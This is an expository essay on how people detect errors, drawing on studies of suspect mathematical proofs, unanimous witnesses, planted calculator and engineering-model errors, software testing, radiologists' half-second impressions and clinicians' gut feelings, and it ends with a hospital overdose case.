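Nobody seems to have measured either rate. Aaronson guessed, half in jest, that at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs are not written in TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. He named two researchers as the only people known to have made real breakthroughs without it. The first commenter named a third, so Aaronson had undercounted the false alarms.

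Readers also have to guess the starting probability. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) gives a big claim from an unlikely source at best a 5% chance of holding up. The sign in the example would reduce that to about 0.4%. Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, put the odds at 10,000 to 1 against proving P ≠ NP by a minor change to techniques from the 1980s. If a referee who approves 90% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones approved such a proof, the odds would still be about 111 to 1 against it. These odds are about whether the proof is correct, as nearly all experts already believe that P ≠ NP.

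Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their effects overstates the evidence when they share a cause. Two independent signs of this strength would reduce a 90% chance that the result is correct to 6%. But an author who doesn't know the field may ignore previous work, miss an impossibility result and use weak techniques all for that reason, so the second and third signs may add little to the first.

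### When witnesses agree too well

Agreement can be suspicious for a similar reason. In the theatre example, a second clerk who started from the same miscopied number got the same wrong answer. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated that when such a shared fault is rare but possible, each further witness who agrees can, beyond some point, make a conclusion less certain.

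One of their cases is the police line-up. They assume that half of all suspects are guilty and take their error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. A witness at a fair line-up identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In their model, 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect looks different from everyone else. A witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

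At these rates, 20,000 suspects would include 9,900 guilty and 9,900 innocent ones in fair line-ups, and 100 of each in biased ones. The table shows how many of them would be identified by every witness.

| Witnesses | Guilty, fair line-up | Innocent, fair line-up | Guilty, biased line-up | Innocent, biased line-up | Chance of guilt if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,148 | 1,320 | 90 | 90 | 79% |
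| 3 | 1,392 | 23 | 73 | 73 | 94% |
| 5 | 376 | 0 | 59 | 59 | 88% |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 59% |

The first few witnesses mainly rule out innocent suspects in fair line-ups. After that, each extra witness removes only a tenth of the suspects in biased line-ups, but about half of the remaining guilty suspects in fair ones, where witnesses often fail to recognise the culprit. By the tenth witness, most of the suspects whom everyone has identified come from biased line-ups, where being identified is not evidence of guilt. The chance of guilt peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the chance peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

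Some disagreement among witnesses makes the case stronger. On the same assumptions, if eight of ten witnesses identify the suspect and two do not, the chance of guilt is about 97%, because two witnesses would rarely fail to identify the suspect if the line-up were biased. Gunn and colleagues find similar reasoning in ancient Jewish law, which required the Sanhedrin, a court that tried capital cases with 23 judges, to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

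The exact figures depend on a simple model in which a line-up is either completely fair or badly biased for every witness. In practice, the police might run it properly for some witnesses and not for others. Also, if witnesses at biased line-ups picked guilty suspects even slightly more often than innocent ones, the chance of guilt would eventually rise again as more witnesses agreed.

Unanimity reduces confidence only when a properly working process would often produce some disagreement. Gunn and colleagues' example from cryptography, the Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers, is different because the test passes every prime. In each round, it rejects a composite (non-prime) number with a probability of at least 3/4, so after k rounds the chance of accepting a composite is at most 1/4ᵏ. But a memory error could change one bit of the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues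 put the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month. After 21 rounds, a memory error is the greater risk. Further passes don't make the number less likely to be prime, but they add almost no evidence that it is. The same is true of repeating Freivalds' test. Protecting against the shared fault, in this case with error-correcting memory, is more useful.

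### Would suspicion have rejected a real breakthrough?

In August 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur announced a primality test that is fast and, unlike Rabin–Miller, never wrong. Their paper, "PRIMES is in P", was nine pages long and solved a famous problem mostly with undergraduate algebra. Kayal and Saxena had just finished their bachelor's degrees. If Aaronson's signs count against real breakthroughs, they should have counted against this paper.

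A commenter under Aaronson's post claimed that it did fail three of them: it presented no new idea, did not build on previous work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed, since he had seen a big new idea when he first read the paper. An earlier test checked whether two algebraic expressions were identical by trying random cases, while the new one needed only a limited set of cases chosen in advance. Nobody had done this before because people had only recently begun to think seriously about removing randomness in this way. The paper also relied on a difficult result in number theory.

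He added that the problem had already been close to a solution. Granville explains in *It is easy to determine whether a given integer is prime* (2004) that the fastest earlier test proven never to be wrong took about d to the power c × log log d steps for a number with d binary digits, where c is a constant. That doesn't meet the formal definition of fast, because the exponent grows with d, but log log d never exceeds 7 in practice. By contrast, Aaronson considers P ≠ NP dozens of steps beyond anything people can prove today.

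Aaronson gave this defence six years later, when everyone knew the proof was right, and a new idea is easier to see in a paper that turned out to be correct. But the experts' reaction at the time also suggests that suspicion did little harm. *PRIMES Is in P* (Bornemann, 2003) reports that the three sent their paper to fifteen experts on a Sunday. Two sent congratulations that evening, and Carl Pomerance, a leading number theorist, verified the result on Monday. By Friday another mathematician had shortened the proof of the main result to one page.

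Still, the commenter had a point about weak techniques. Granville writes that most of the key ideas were already widely known and that the test was shockingly simple. He thinks the three succeeded partly because they were not number theorists and knew less about what was supposed to be too hard. A specialist who relied on a sense of what such simple methods could achieve might have dismissed the paper, or never tried the approach.

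The paper also had advantages that other breakthroughs may lack. Agrawal had published a related primality test a few years earlier, and another commenter, Paul Beame, gave that as a reason to take the new one seriously. The paper was also quick to check, since it was nine pages of elementary algebra. If readers used the same signs to decide what to read, a correct two-hundred-page proof by an unknown author might wait for years. We can't tell from this case how often that happens.

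The signs would not have helped a reader find an error in the number theory behind the paper. Agrawal and his colleagues relied on a 1985 estimate by Étienne Fouvry, whose methods they had tried to learn before giving up. Fouvry had overlooked a condition in a lemma he cited. Correcting this changed a constant from 0.1687 to 0.1683, but the theorem still held because any positive value would have been enough. A reader could find the error only by comparing Fouvry's use of the lemma with the conditions under which it holds.

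## Experiments with planted errors

To count how many errors a check misses, a researcher has to know which errors the work contains. Researchers usually plant a mistake in a calculation, a model or a program, give the work to people who don't know about the mistake, and count how many object. If they give other people a correct version, they can count false alarms too. Nobody has measured either rate for Aaronson's warning signs, but several researchers have done so for simpler checks. Their catch rates depend on which errors they chose to plant, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the rates.

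### Calculators that show wrong answers

In 1980, Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt reported an experiment with a calculator they had wired to give incorrect answers. According to Craghead (1991), in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*, students and adults who were good at estimating had to check their estimates on the calculator. They usually accepted its answer and assumed that they had estimated badly.

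These people had done a top-level check and noticed a difference, but they decided the check was wrong. That can be reasonable when the difference is small, because wrong answers are rare and most alarms from a rough estimate are false. It is less reasonable when the difference is large. If one calculator answer in a hundred is more than double what it should be, and a good estimator is off by that much only once in a thousand times, there will be about ten real alarms for every false one, so it is a mistake to keep trusting the calculator.

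In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) measured how large an error had to be before students reacted. They told undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program, and gave them six problems and an on-screen calculator. In the first study, the calculator added 15% to two of the answers for 120 students and worked properly for another 120. In one of these problems, students had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. The answer is 52, but the faulty calculator showed 60. In the other, they had to find the price of one credit hour if a student pays 6,766 dollars for twelve. The answer is 563.83 dollars, but the calculator showed 648.

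LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they retyped the problem or entered the right answer after seeing the wrong one. Of the students who used the faulty calculator, 20 of 94 (21%) were suspicious about the age problem and 8 of 109 (7%) about the tuition problem. Only four of the 120 students mentioned a problem when asked for feedback at the end. With the working calculator, fewer than 2% retyped the age problem and nobody retyped the tuition problem. The students raised very few false alarms, mainly because they rarely questioned the calculator.

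The researchers then tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on 61 people in pilot studies. Only the largest made a substantial difference. At 120%, the grandmother is 114 years old and a credit hour costs about 1,240 dollars. They used 120% errors in a second study with 120 students at another university and added two problems in which the answer was impossible for a different reason. The calculator gave a negative product for two negative numbers in one problem and added 3 to the product of two numbers smaller than 1 in the other. In a third study, the researchers repeated the second with 122 students and offered a chance to win a gift card for good performance.

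| Problem | Correct answer | Answer shown | Suspicious, no reward | Suspicious, chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Price of a credit hour | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages here come from the counts. LaCour and colleagues report 52% and 38% for the first two problems in the third study, which don't match the counts beside them.

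The price of a credit hour is easy to check by dividing 6,766 by 10, which gives about 677. Dividing by 12 has to give less, which rules out 1,240 but would not have ruled out the 648 of the first study. In the second study, 85% of the students who used the calculator showed no suspicion of 1,240. They could probably have divided by 10, but earlier research that LaCour and colleagues cite found that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it. Craghead cites studies in which many students who were asked for an estimate worked out the exact answer and rounded it. Such an estimate repeats any mistake in the calculation, so it cannot be used to check the answer.

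### What made students suspicious

Half of the students saw the first six problems as word problems and half saw bare arithmetic, such as "What is 1,994 minus 1,942?" In the second study, the odds of being suspicious were about eight times as high with the word problems, according to the model that LaCour and colleagues fitted. The odds were only about 13% higher for each extra correct answer on a 28-question numeracy test. The word problems therefore had about the same effect as 18 more correct answers, on a test where the average student got about half the questions right.

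The size of the error also seems to have mattered mainly in word problems. When LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies, they found that raising the error from 15% to 120% made students much more suspicious of answers to word problems but had no clear effect on students who saw bare arithmetic. A student who subtracts 1,942 from 1,994 and gets 114 has to think about the arithmetic to see the mistake, but if the answer is a grandmother's age, the student already knows that grandmothers are rarely that old. Fewer students objected to the wrong answer about the cost of a credit hour, perhaps partly because people have less idea what one costs, although the division is also harder. The comparison between studies is weaker evidence than the comparison within them, because the students in the first study came from a different university.

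Making students wait four seconds for each answer had no detectable effect in the first study. The researchers had hoped students would estimate the answer while they waited. The chance of a gift card did not make students more suspicious either, although it seems to have made them try harder, since the average numeracy score was 16.6 in the third study and 14.4 in the first two. Trying harder may not help people who assume they don't need to check the calculator. Even the students who became suspicious kept using the calculator about as often as before.

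One further problem involved no false answer. The students had to simplify −5.25², which by convention means squaring 5.25 and then putting the minus sign in front, giving −27.5625. Only 7 of the 120 students in the second study got it right. Most of them multiplied 5.25 by itself on the calculator, and 93% of those then gave the positive number because they thought the two minus signs cancel. If the calculator had shown the correct answer, these students might well have thought it was wrong, because they would have checked it against a mistaken expectation.

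These rates apply only to people who used the calculator. In the second study, 33 of the 120 students did not use it for the age problem, probably because they could subtract in their heads. These students might have been the quickest to notice a wrong answer, so the rate for all students could have been higher. Some students may also have had doubts without retyping anything. At the end of that study, 39% of the students said they had been suspicious.

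### An engineering model with two masses swapped

The students may have known too little. *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (Savoie and Frey, 2012) studied 54 technical staff at Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company that does much of its work in space and defence. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and most had graduate degrees in engineering or science. The mistake in the model concerned first-year university mechanics.

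Each engineer used a computer simulation of a small catapult driven by rubber bands and tried to make a ball land as close as possible to a target 2.44 metres away. They chose between two settings for each of seven factors, including the number of rubber bands, the launch angle and the material of the arm. The engineers did not know that Savoie and Frey had swapped the masses of the magnesium and aluminium arms. Aluminium is heavier, so a real catapult throws less far with an aluminium arm, but the simulated one threw farther with it. The arm's material had the third-largest effect on the distance, after the number of rubber bands and the initial pullback. Savoie and Frey told the engineers to treat the simulation as if a colleague had given it to them and they were running it for the first time.

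They randomly assigned the engineers to two ways of exploring the design. Half changed one factor at a time, starting from a standard set-up and keeping each change if the ball landed closer to the target. The other half used a *fractional factorial design*, a fixed plan of eight runs in which any two runs differ in four of the seven factors. Statisticians recommend such plans because every run helps to estimate the effect of every factor, which makes the estimates as precise as eight runs allow.

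Afterwards, Savoie and Frey asked the engineers whether the results had seemed reasonable and, if not, which factor was the problem. They counted the mistake as found only if the engineer expressed doubt and named the arm before hearing that there was a mistake. Fourteen of the 27 engineers who had changed one factor at a time found it, compared with one of the 27 who had used the eight-run plan. If the method made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 10,000 experiments.

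The first two runs of the plan show why the plan made the mistake so hard to see. Four settings change between them. The table shows how much each change affects the distance, based on the coefficients Savoie and Frey calculated from the correct model. It leaves out the small interactions between factors. A negative number means a shorter throw.

| Change | Real catapult | Faulty simulation |
|---|---|---|
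| Three rubber bands to two | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Magnesium arm to aluminium | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Launch angle from 60° to 45° | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Air temperature from 22°C to 0°C | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| All four together | −0.50 | 0.00 |

An engineer who changes only the arm needs to know only that a heavier arm shortens the throw. When the simulation gives a longer one, something is wrong, and the arm is the obvious place to look. An engineer who goes from the first run of the plan to the second sees almost no change in distance. To find that odd, he has to know that removing a rubber band and fitting a heavier arm shorten the throw much more than the lower launch angle lengthens it. Few people could judge that without calculating it, and even then any of the four factors could be to blame.

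### Surprise as an alarm

Before each run after the first, the engineers predicted where the ball would land. Savoie and Frey filmed the engineers' reactions to the result, and two analysts independently judged whether each engineer looked surprised. The table uses the 305 reactions where the analysts agreed and it was clear whether the swapped masses affected the engineer's comparison.

| Method | Surprised when the mistake affected the comparison | Surprised when it did not |
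|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 22 of 26 (85%) | 52 of 131 (40%) |
| Eight-run plan | 22 of 46 (48%) | 43 of 102 (42%) |

With the eight-run plan, the engineers looked surprised almost as often at sound comparisons as at faulty ones, so their surprise did not help identify the mistake. With one factor at a time, they looked surprised about twice as often at faulty comparisons as at sound ones (85% against 40%). Savoie and Frey write that surprise was almost four times as common, but that is impossible, because four times 40% is 160%. Their figure of 3.9 is the ratio of the percentages of engineers who did not look surprised, 60% for sound comparisons and 15% for faulty ones.

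Surprise was often a false alarm, even in the group that did well. Of the 74 times these engineers looked surprised, only 22 (30%) involved the mistake. On the videotapes, some engineers looked surprised when the result was very close to their prediction, perhaps because they had not been confident in the prediction. Surprise is probably more useful when there is only one change to look into, because the engineer can quickly work out whether it makes sense.

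Savoie and Frey also measured how well the engineers understood the catapult. At the start, each engineer predicted whether changing each of the seven factors would increase or decrease the ball's distance, and the number of correct predictions was the engineer's knowledge score. The next table shows the chance of finding the mistake, calculated from Savoie and Frey's regression.

| Knowledge score | One factor at a time | Eight-run plan |
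|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 23% | 1% |
| Average | 47% | 3% |
| One standard deviation above average | 73% | 7% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 89% | 19% |

Knowledge helped, but in this model an engineer with an excellent score who used the plan was less likely to find the mistake than one with a below-average score who changed one factor at a time. Changing one factor at a time multiplied the odds of finding it by about 34, while a knowledge score one standard deviation higher multiplied them by three. The estimate of 34 is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to more than 300) because only one person who used the plan found the mistake. The size of the difference also depends on which two methods Savoie and Frey chose to compare, and a plan that changed two factors at a time might have produced a result somewhere in between.

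This seems to be because people can be surprised only if they expected something else. An engineer may know that a heavier arm shortens the throw but have no expectation about what happens when the arm, bands, angle and temperature all change together. Knowledge of the subject therefore does not help much unless the people checking have a question they can use it to answer.

But this can't be the whole explanation. After the eight runs, the engineers who used the plan received estimates of each factor's effect on its own, including the arm's. The estimate for the arm had the wrong sign, and they had all predicted the sign of that effect at the beginning. Savoie and Frey suggest three reasons why they didn't object. The engineers may have been reluctant to question results that came from a statistical method, they may have forgotten their predictions, or the extra effort of following the plan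 may have left them too tired to notice. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons mattered. If forgetting is the main one, printing the predictions next to the results might be enough.

Savoie and Frey recommend supplementing statistical plans with a few comparisons simple enough to understand fully. The engineer starts from a familiar case and reduces the number of changes until they have a firm expectation about the result. This works like Pólya's test of letting one edge of the box shrink to zero, since both replace a question that nobody can answer by inspection with one that people can.

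Savoie and Frey warn that they tested one model with one mistake at one company, and that other researchers need to repeat the experiment. They invited about 750 people, and 56 agreed to take part. All the engineers received the faulty model, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have blamed the arm, or some other factor, in a correct model. Savoie and Frey had the engineers make predictions before each run to keep them from following the procedure without thinking. Engineers who don't have to make predictions might find fewer mistakes, whichever method they use.

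### Three ways of checking a structural design

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) used surveys to study three common ways engineers check designs for buildings and bridges. In *self-checking*, designers check their own work. In *independent detailed checking*, another engineer checks the design in detail. *Overview checking* looks at the design as a whole and is the closest of the three to a top-level check. Stewart and Melchers note that a large proportion of structural failures result from human error during design, and that adequate checking could have prevented many of them.

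They proposed a separate mathematical model for each way of checking and used the models to examine the effects of error size, available time and the checker's experience. These factors probably affect each kind of check differently. If an overview check works like a Fermi estimate, it should catch a beam with a tenth of the necessary strength much more often than one that is 10% too weak, and experience should help because an experienced engineer has a better idea of how large the beam should be. Time should matter more for a detailed check. A checker who has two hours to go through calculations that take four will probably miss any error in the second half, however large. Designers who check their own work can find slips, but if they have misunderstood the load on a floor, they will probably misunderstand it again.

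Stewart and Melchers compared their models with limited data from the surveys and called the results preliminary. The models are therefore better treated as hypotheses about what affects a check than as a source of catch rates for a design office.

### Reading a program and running it

Software is convenient for comparing the two kinds of check because a program can be read step by step or run and judged by its output. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) compared several ways of finding faults in four small programs, with 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students as participants.

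In one method, *code reading by stepwise abstraction*, the reader works out what each small block of code does, combines these descriptions into a description of the whole program and compares that with the specification, the document that says what the program should do. This is a stepwise check with a comparison at the end. In another method, *functional testing*, testers choose inputs from the specification, run the program and look for wrong outputs. They don't need to know how the program works, so this is a top-level check. In a third method, *structural testing*, testers choose inputs so that every statement in the program runs at least once.

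The professionals found more faults, and more per hour, by reading than by either kind of testing. One group of students did about equally well with reading and functional testing, and worse with structural testing. The other group did equally well with all three methods. Reading a program well may take years to learn, in which case experiments with students would underestimate how effective it is.

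The methods also found different kinds of faults. Reading was best at finding interface faults, which are errors in how parts of a program pass information to one another, such as when one routine supplies a length in centimetres to another that expects metres. Functional testing was best at finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch or repeats a step too many times. A reader can easily misjudge whether a loop will run nine times or ten, but a well-chosen test will show it. Basili and Selby also asked people to estimate what percentage of the faults they had found. The readers' estimates were the most accurate and the functional testers' the least. Functional testers see only the program's outputs, so they have little way of knowing which faults their tests missed.

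Later researchers repeated the comparison and did not find reading better overall. *Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques* (Wood, Roper and colleagues, 1997) reported that, among students, the three methods were about equally effective on average, and that which one did best depended on the program and its faults. Combining methods worked much better than using any one alone. We would expect this if each method tends to miss different faults, just as redoing a multiplication and comparing it with the source miss different errors in the theatre example.

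### Checks that can see inside a program

Functional testers see only the final output. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) studied how much it helps to check the intermediate results as well. They used programs written independently to the same specification for an aerospace application. The faults were the original programmers' own mistakes, so they were more realistic than planted ones.

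One kind of check, *voting*, used only the programs' outputs. Several versions of the program receive the same input, and if one gives a different answer from the others, it is probably wrong. The other kind used *self-checks*, extra pieces of code that test whether values inside the program make sense while it runs. Each of 24 programmers wrote self-checks from the specification alone, then added more after reading one of the programs.

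The self-checks revealed faults that voting had missed, even though the researchers had previously compared 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues say this is because self-checks can examine the program's internal state. Suppose a program has to decide whether an angle is greater than 45 degrees, and it calculates 80 degrees when the true angle is 70. Its final answer is still "yes", so comparing final answers won't reveal the fault on this input, but a check on the angle itself could. Voting will find the fault only when the true angle is close enough to 45 degrees for the mistake to change the answer, and such inputs may be rare.

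Voting on the versions' intermediate results would not solve this problem, because independently written programs may reach the same answer through different intermediate values. Requiring those values to match would remove much of the independence that makes voting useful.

The programmers differed greatly in how well they wrote self-checks. Some checks would have worked elsewhere in the program, and many reported errors that did not exist. Checks based on the specification were more effective when combined with checks written after reading the program. Reading the program seems to have shown people what could go wrong, but someone who follows the author's reasoning may also come to share the author's mistakes.

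### How far the results agree

The clearest common finding in these experiments is that people needed to know what to expect of the particular result in front of them. Students objected to the number 114 more readily when it was a grandmother's age than when it was not, and engineers noticed the swapped masses when they knew which way the result should move. But an expectation is not sufficient, because people can give it up when a machine gives a different answer, as in the experiment by Reys and colleagues.

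The evidence on error size is more limited. LaCour and colleagues varied size directly and found that an error in a word problem had to more than double the answer before most people noticed it, even in the easier problem. Stewart and Melchers included size in their models but had few data to test them, and Savoie and Frey planted only one error. In software, the numerical size of an error often matters less than how many inputs the fault affects, because a fault that produces a wildly wrong answer once in a million runs can escape a very large number of tests.

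Most of the evidence on classes of error comes from software, where reading a program found different faults from running it. The calculator studies do not show that one class of wrong answer is generally easier to notice than another. An impossible minus sign was about as noticeable as an impossible age, and an impossible product of decimals was harder to notice than either, at least when there was no reward.

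These results may not apply to experts, because many of the participants were students, and students and professionals differed in Basili and Selby's experiment. An accountant who has seen thousands of invoices has expectations that an undergraduate lacks. But experienced people do not always use what they know, as the Draper engineers showed when they followed the eight-run plan.

The tasks were also short. The catapult experiment took a few hours at most, but engineers may work with a real model for weeks and have time to return to a result that bothered them. On the other hand, two of the first six calculator answers were wrong, a far higher error rate than people meet in ordinary life. Someone who has seen a thousand correct answers in a row may pay less attention to the next one than a student who has seen two. We can't tell from these experiments which difference matters more, or how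 often experts are right when they reject an answer on general impression alone.

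## Quick judgments in medicine and overall checks in auditing

Doctors and auditors often form an impression of a whole case before they examine the details, and they sometimes learn later whether they were right. A biopsy shows whether a woman had cancer, and an auditor who goes through the invoices may find the error that made a total look odd. Researchers have used such outcomes to measure how often these impressions are right.

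Most of the medical studies measure how well doctors detect disease, not how well they detect mistakes in someone's work. A breast X-ray has no steps to check and no author whose mistakes the doctor reading it might share. The studies can show that an expert's impression contains information the expert can't explain, but their detection rates don't apply to proofs or calculations. Research on doctors' gut feelings about sick children is closer to error checking, because those doctors doubted a conclusion they had just reached. Auditing is the closest, since auditors look for mistakes in accounts that other people prepared.

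### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists often say that a mammogram looked bad before they had found anything wrong in it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016). They showed experienced radiologists each image for half a second, covered it, and asked for a rating on a scale from "certainly recall this patient" to "certainly normal". In most of the experiments, the radiologists also marked where they thought the abnormality was. According to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), the radiologists had about 20 years' experience on average and identified abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time.

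To account for false alarms as well, the researchers used d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average ratings of abnormal and normal images, in standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. For images of a single breast, d′ was 1.16. If the ratings follow normal distributions, a radiologist with that d′ could catch 72% of the abnormal images while wrongly flagging 28% of the normal ones.

A glimpse is far too inaccurate for screening. Of 10,000 women who attend, about 30 have cancer. According to the North American figures that Evans and colleagues cite, radiologists reading the images normally find 21 to 24 of these cases and recall about 1,000 women in total. A radiologist who relied on a glimpse and recalled as many women would find about 14. The comparison is rough because the images in the experiment were not a random sample from a screening clinic.

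The radiologists also did better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. Their d′ was 0.59, which corresponds to catching 62% of the abnormal cases and wrongly flagging 38% of the normal ones. They could also tell small patches of tissue from such breasts apart from normal patches, though only just. When Evans and colleagues removed the fine detail from whole images, d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26, but removing the coarse structure made no significant difference. The impression therefore seems to come partly from the fine texture of the tissue. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar signal in mammograms that radiologists had reported as normal, from women who later developed cancer.

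In these cases, the radiologists could not have pointed to a tumour, because the image did not contain one. An expert who can't say what is wrong may still be responding to something real.

### Whether the radiologists knew where to look

In Evans and colleagues' experiments, radiologists did no better than chance at marking the tumour in images that contained one. The researchers concluded that radiologists can tell from a first glimpse that something is wrong, but not where.

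Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, questioned this because a result not significantly better than chance doesn't prove that the radiologists knew nothing about the location, and because a click just outside the tumour had counted as a complete failure. They ran their own experiment with 12 experienced readers and 160 images, half of which contained a single mass. The table shows how well the readers detected the masses and how often they clicked on one after correctly reporting it. Random clicks would hit the mass 4.4% of the time.

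| Breast tissue | Time shown | Detection (d′) | Clicks on the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | ¼ second | 2.4 | 35% |
| Low density | 1 second | 2.3 | 55% |
| High density | ¼ second | 0.4 | 11% |
| High density | 1 second | 0.8 | 24% |

Dense tissue hides masses, so the high-density images more closely match the difficult ones that Evans and colleagues used. Even on these images, the readers beat chance after a quarter of a second. When Carrigan and colleagues also accepted clicks within 27 millimetres of the mass, the figure rose from 11% to 20%, compared with 9% for random clicks. In dense tissue, lucky guesses could account for every case where a reader detected a mass but clicked in the wrong place.

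The two experiments may not conflict as much as they seem to. All of Carrigan and colleagues' abnormal images had a distinct mass, whereas some of those in the earlier research had only distorted tissue, which has no clear edge to click on. A rough sense of a tumour's location also can't explain the results for the healthy breast. Radiologists probably get a general impression of the tissue, plus some idea of where to look if there is something to see. Whoever follows up can check a suspicious spot quickly, but has to search the whole image if they know only that something is wrong.

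### The same images a month later

A first impression can't be a very good guide if it changes from one day to the next. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, had 39 readers rate 160 mammograms after seeing each for half a second, and rate them again at least a month later. The cancers were hard to detect, since one of the two radiologists who originally read each case had missed the cancer.

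Gandomkar and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the two sets of ratings match perfectly. Only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, which the researchers treat as the minimum for a reliable measure, and none reached 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. Agreement between different readers was only 0.31. The researchers concluded that a radiologist who gets no bad impression from an image should keep searching.

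More time doesn't seem to improve radiologists' first impressions much. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) again found that radiologists did better than chance after looking for half a second, with no consistent difference when they could look for as long as they liked.

A weak and unsteady signal can still be useful as a second check if it catches cases that a careful reading misses. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* reports that first impressions add to the information that people and computer programs get from inspecting a mammogram in detail. Gandomkar and colleagues also note that, in their earlier research, the radiologists who did best with a glimpse were not necessarily the best at ordinary reading. This suggests that the two ways of reading do not lead to all the same mistakes.

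### Doctors who felt that something was wrong

General practitioners see many children with coughs and fevers, very few of whom are seriously ill. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 children and teenagers who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium. At the first visit, the doctors recorded their clinical assessment and whether they had a feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. The researchers then checked hospital records to see who had a serious infection, such as meningitis or pneumonia. The doctors recorded their feelings before anyone knew the outcome, so the results did not depend on them remembering their false alarms.

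Of the children whom doctors had assessed as not seriously ill, 0.2% were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection, according to Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners. Acting on gut feeling would have caught two of these six missed cases, but it would also have raised 44 false alarms. The bottom-right number in the table is approximate.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
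|---|---|---|
| Doctor felt something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no such feeling | 4 | about 3,300 |

The feeling was present in 33% of the serious cases (its *sensitivity*) and in about 1.3% of the other children (its false-alarm rate). It was therefore about 25 times as common in children with a serious infection as in those without one, a figure called the *likelihood ratio*. The feeling raised a child's estimated chance of serious infection from about 0.2% to 4%, but 22 of every 23 alarms were false.

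The absence of the feeling was much less informative, lowering the chance only from about 0.18% to 0.12%. A review in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, suggested that the absence of a gut feeling might be more useful than its presence, but that doesn't seem right for children the doctor has already judged not to be seriously ill.

These results rest on six missed cases, and the feeling caught two of them, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. The feeling was also not an independent check, because it came from the same doctor who made the clinical assessment. But it drew on information that the assessment may have underrated, especially parents' statements that this illness was unlike any their child had had before.

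Two later studies were less encouraging. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that, in children with fever, a gut feeling of serious illness was of limited value in predicting a serious bacterial infection, especially when it came from a doctor still in training. A sense of reassurance did predict that the child had no such infection. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a large study of children with respiratory infections, found no strong evidence that children who gave doctors a bad feeling did worse over the next 30 days, after adjusting for other differences between the children.

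In the study of respiratory infections, doctors who had a bad feeling about a child were much more likely to prescribe antibiotics or send the child to hospital the same day. If the treatment worked, a correct feeling would look like a false alarm, because the child would not become seriously ill. Many records of expert judgment have this problem. The researchers also adjusted for other signs of illness, so a feeling that only summed up those signs would appear to add nothing, even if it was often right.

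In advice quoted by the University of Oxford, Van den Bruel says a bad feeling about a child should make the doctor consider a full and careful examination, a second opinion from someone more experienced, or clear instructions to the parents about when to come back. She does not suggest treating the child because of the feeling alone. Van den Bruel and Thompson also describe a rule that combines the feeling with other signs. The rule largely rules out serious infection if the doctor has no bad feeling and the child has no breathlessness, no temperature above 39.5°C and, if aged between one and two and a half, no diarrhoea. It catches 97% of serious infections but wrongly flags 13% of children without one.

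### Thirty-nine pills

In July 2013, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) admitted 16-year-old Pablo Garcia for a colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, but the order called for 38½. Robert Wachter, then head of hospital medicine at UCSF, tells the story in *The Digital Doctor*, his book about the benefits and harms of computers in medicine (UCSF, 2015).

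According to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), 39 pills seemed like a lot to Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39. Levitt wondered whether the patient, Garcia, was in a research programme. She gave him the pills, which filled half a cup, and he had a seizure hours later.

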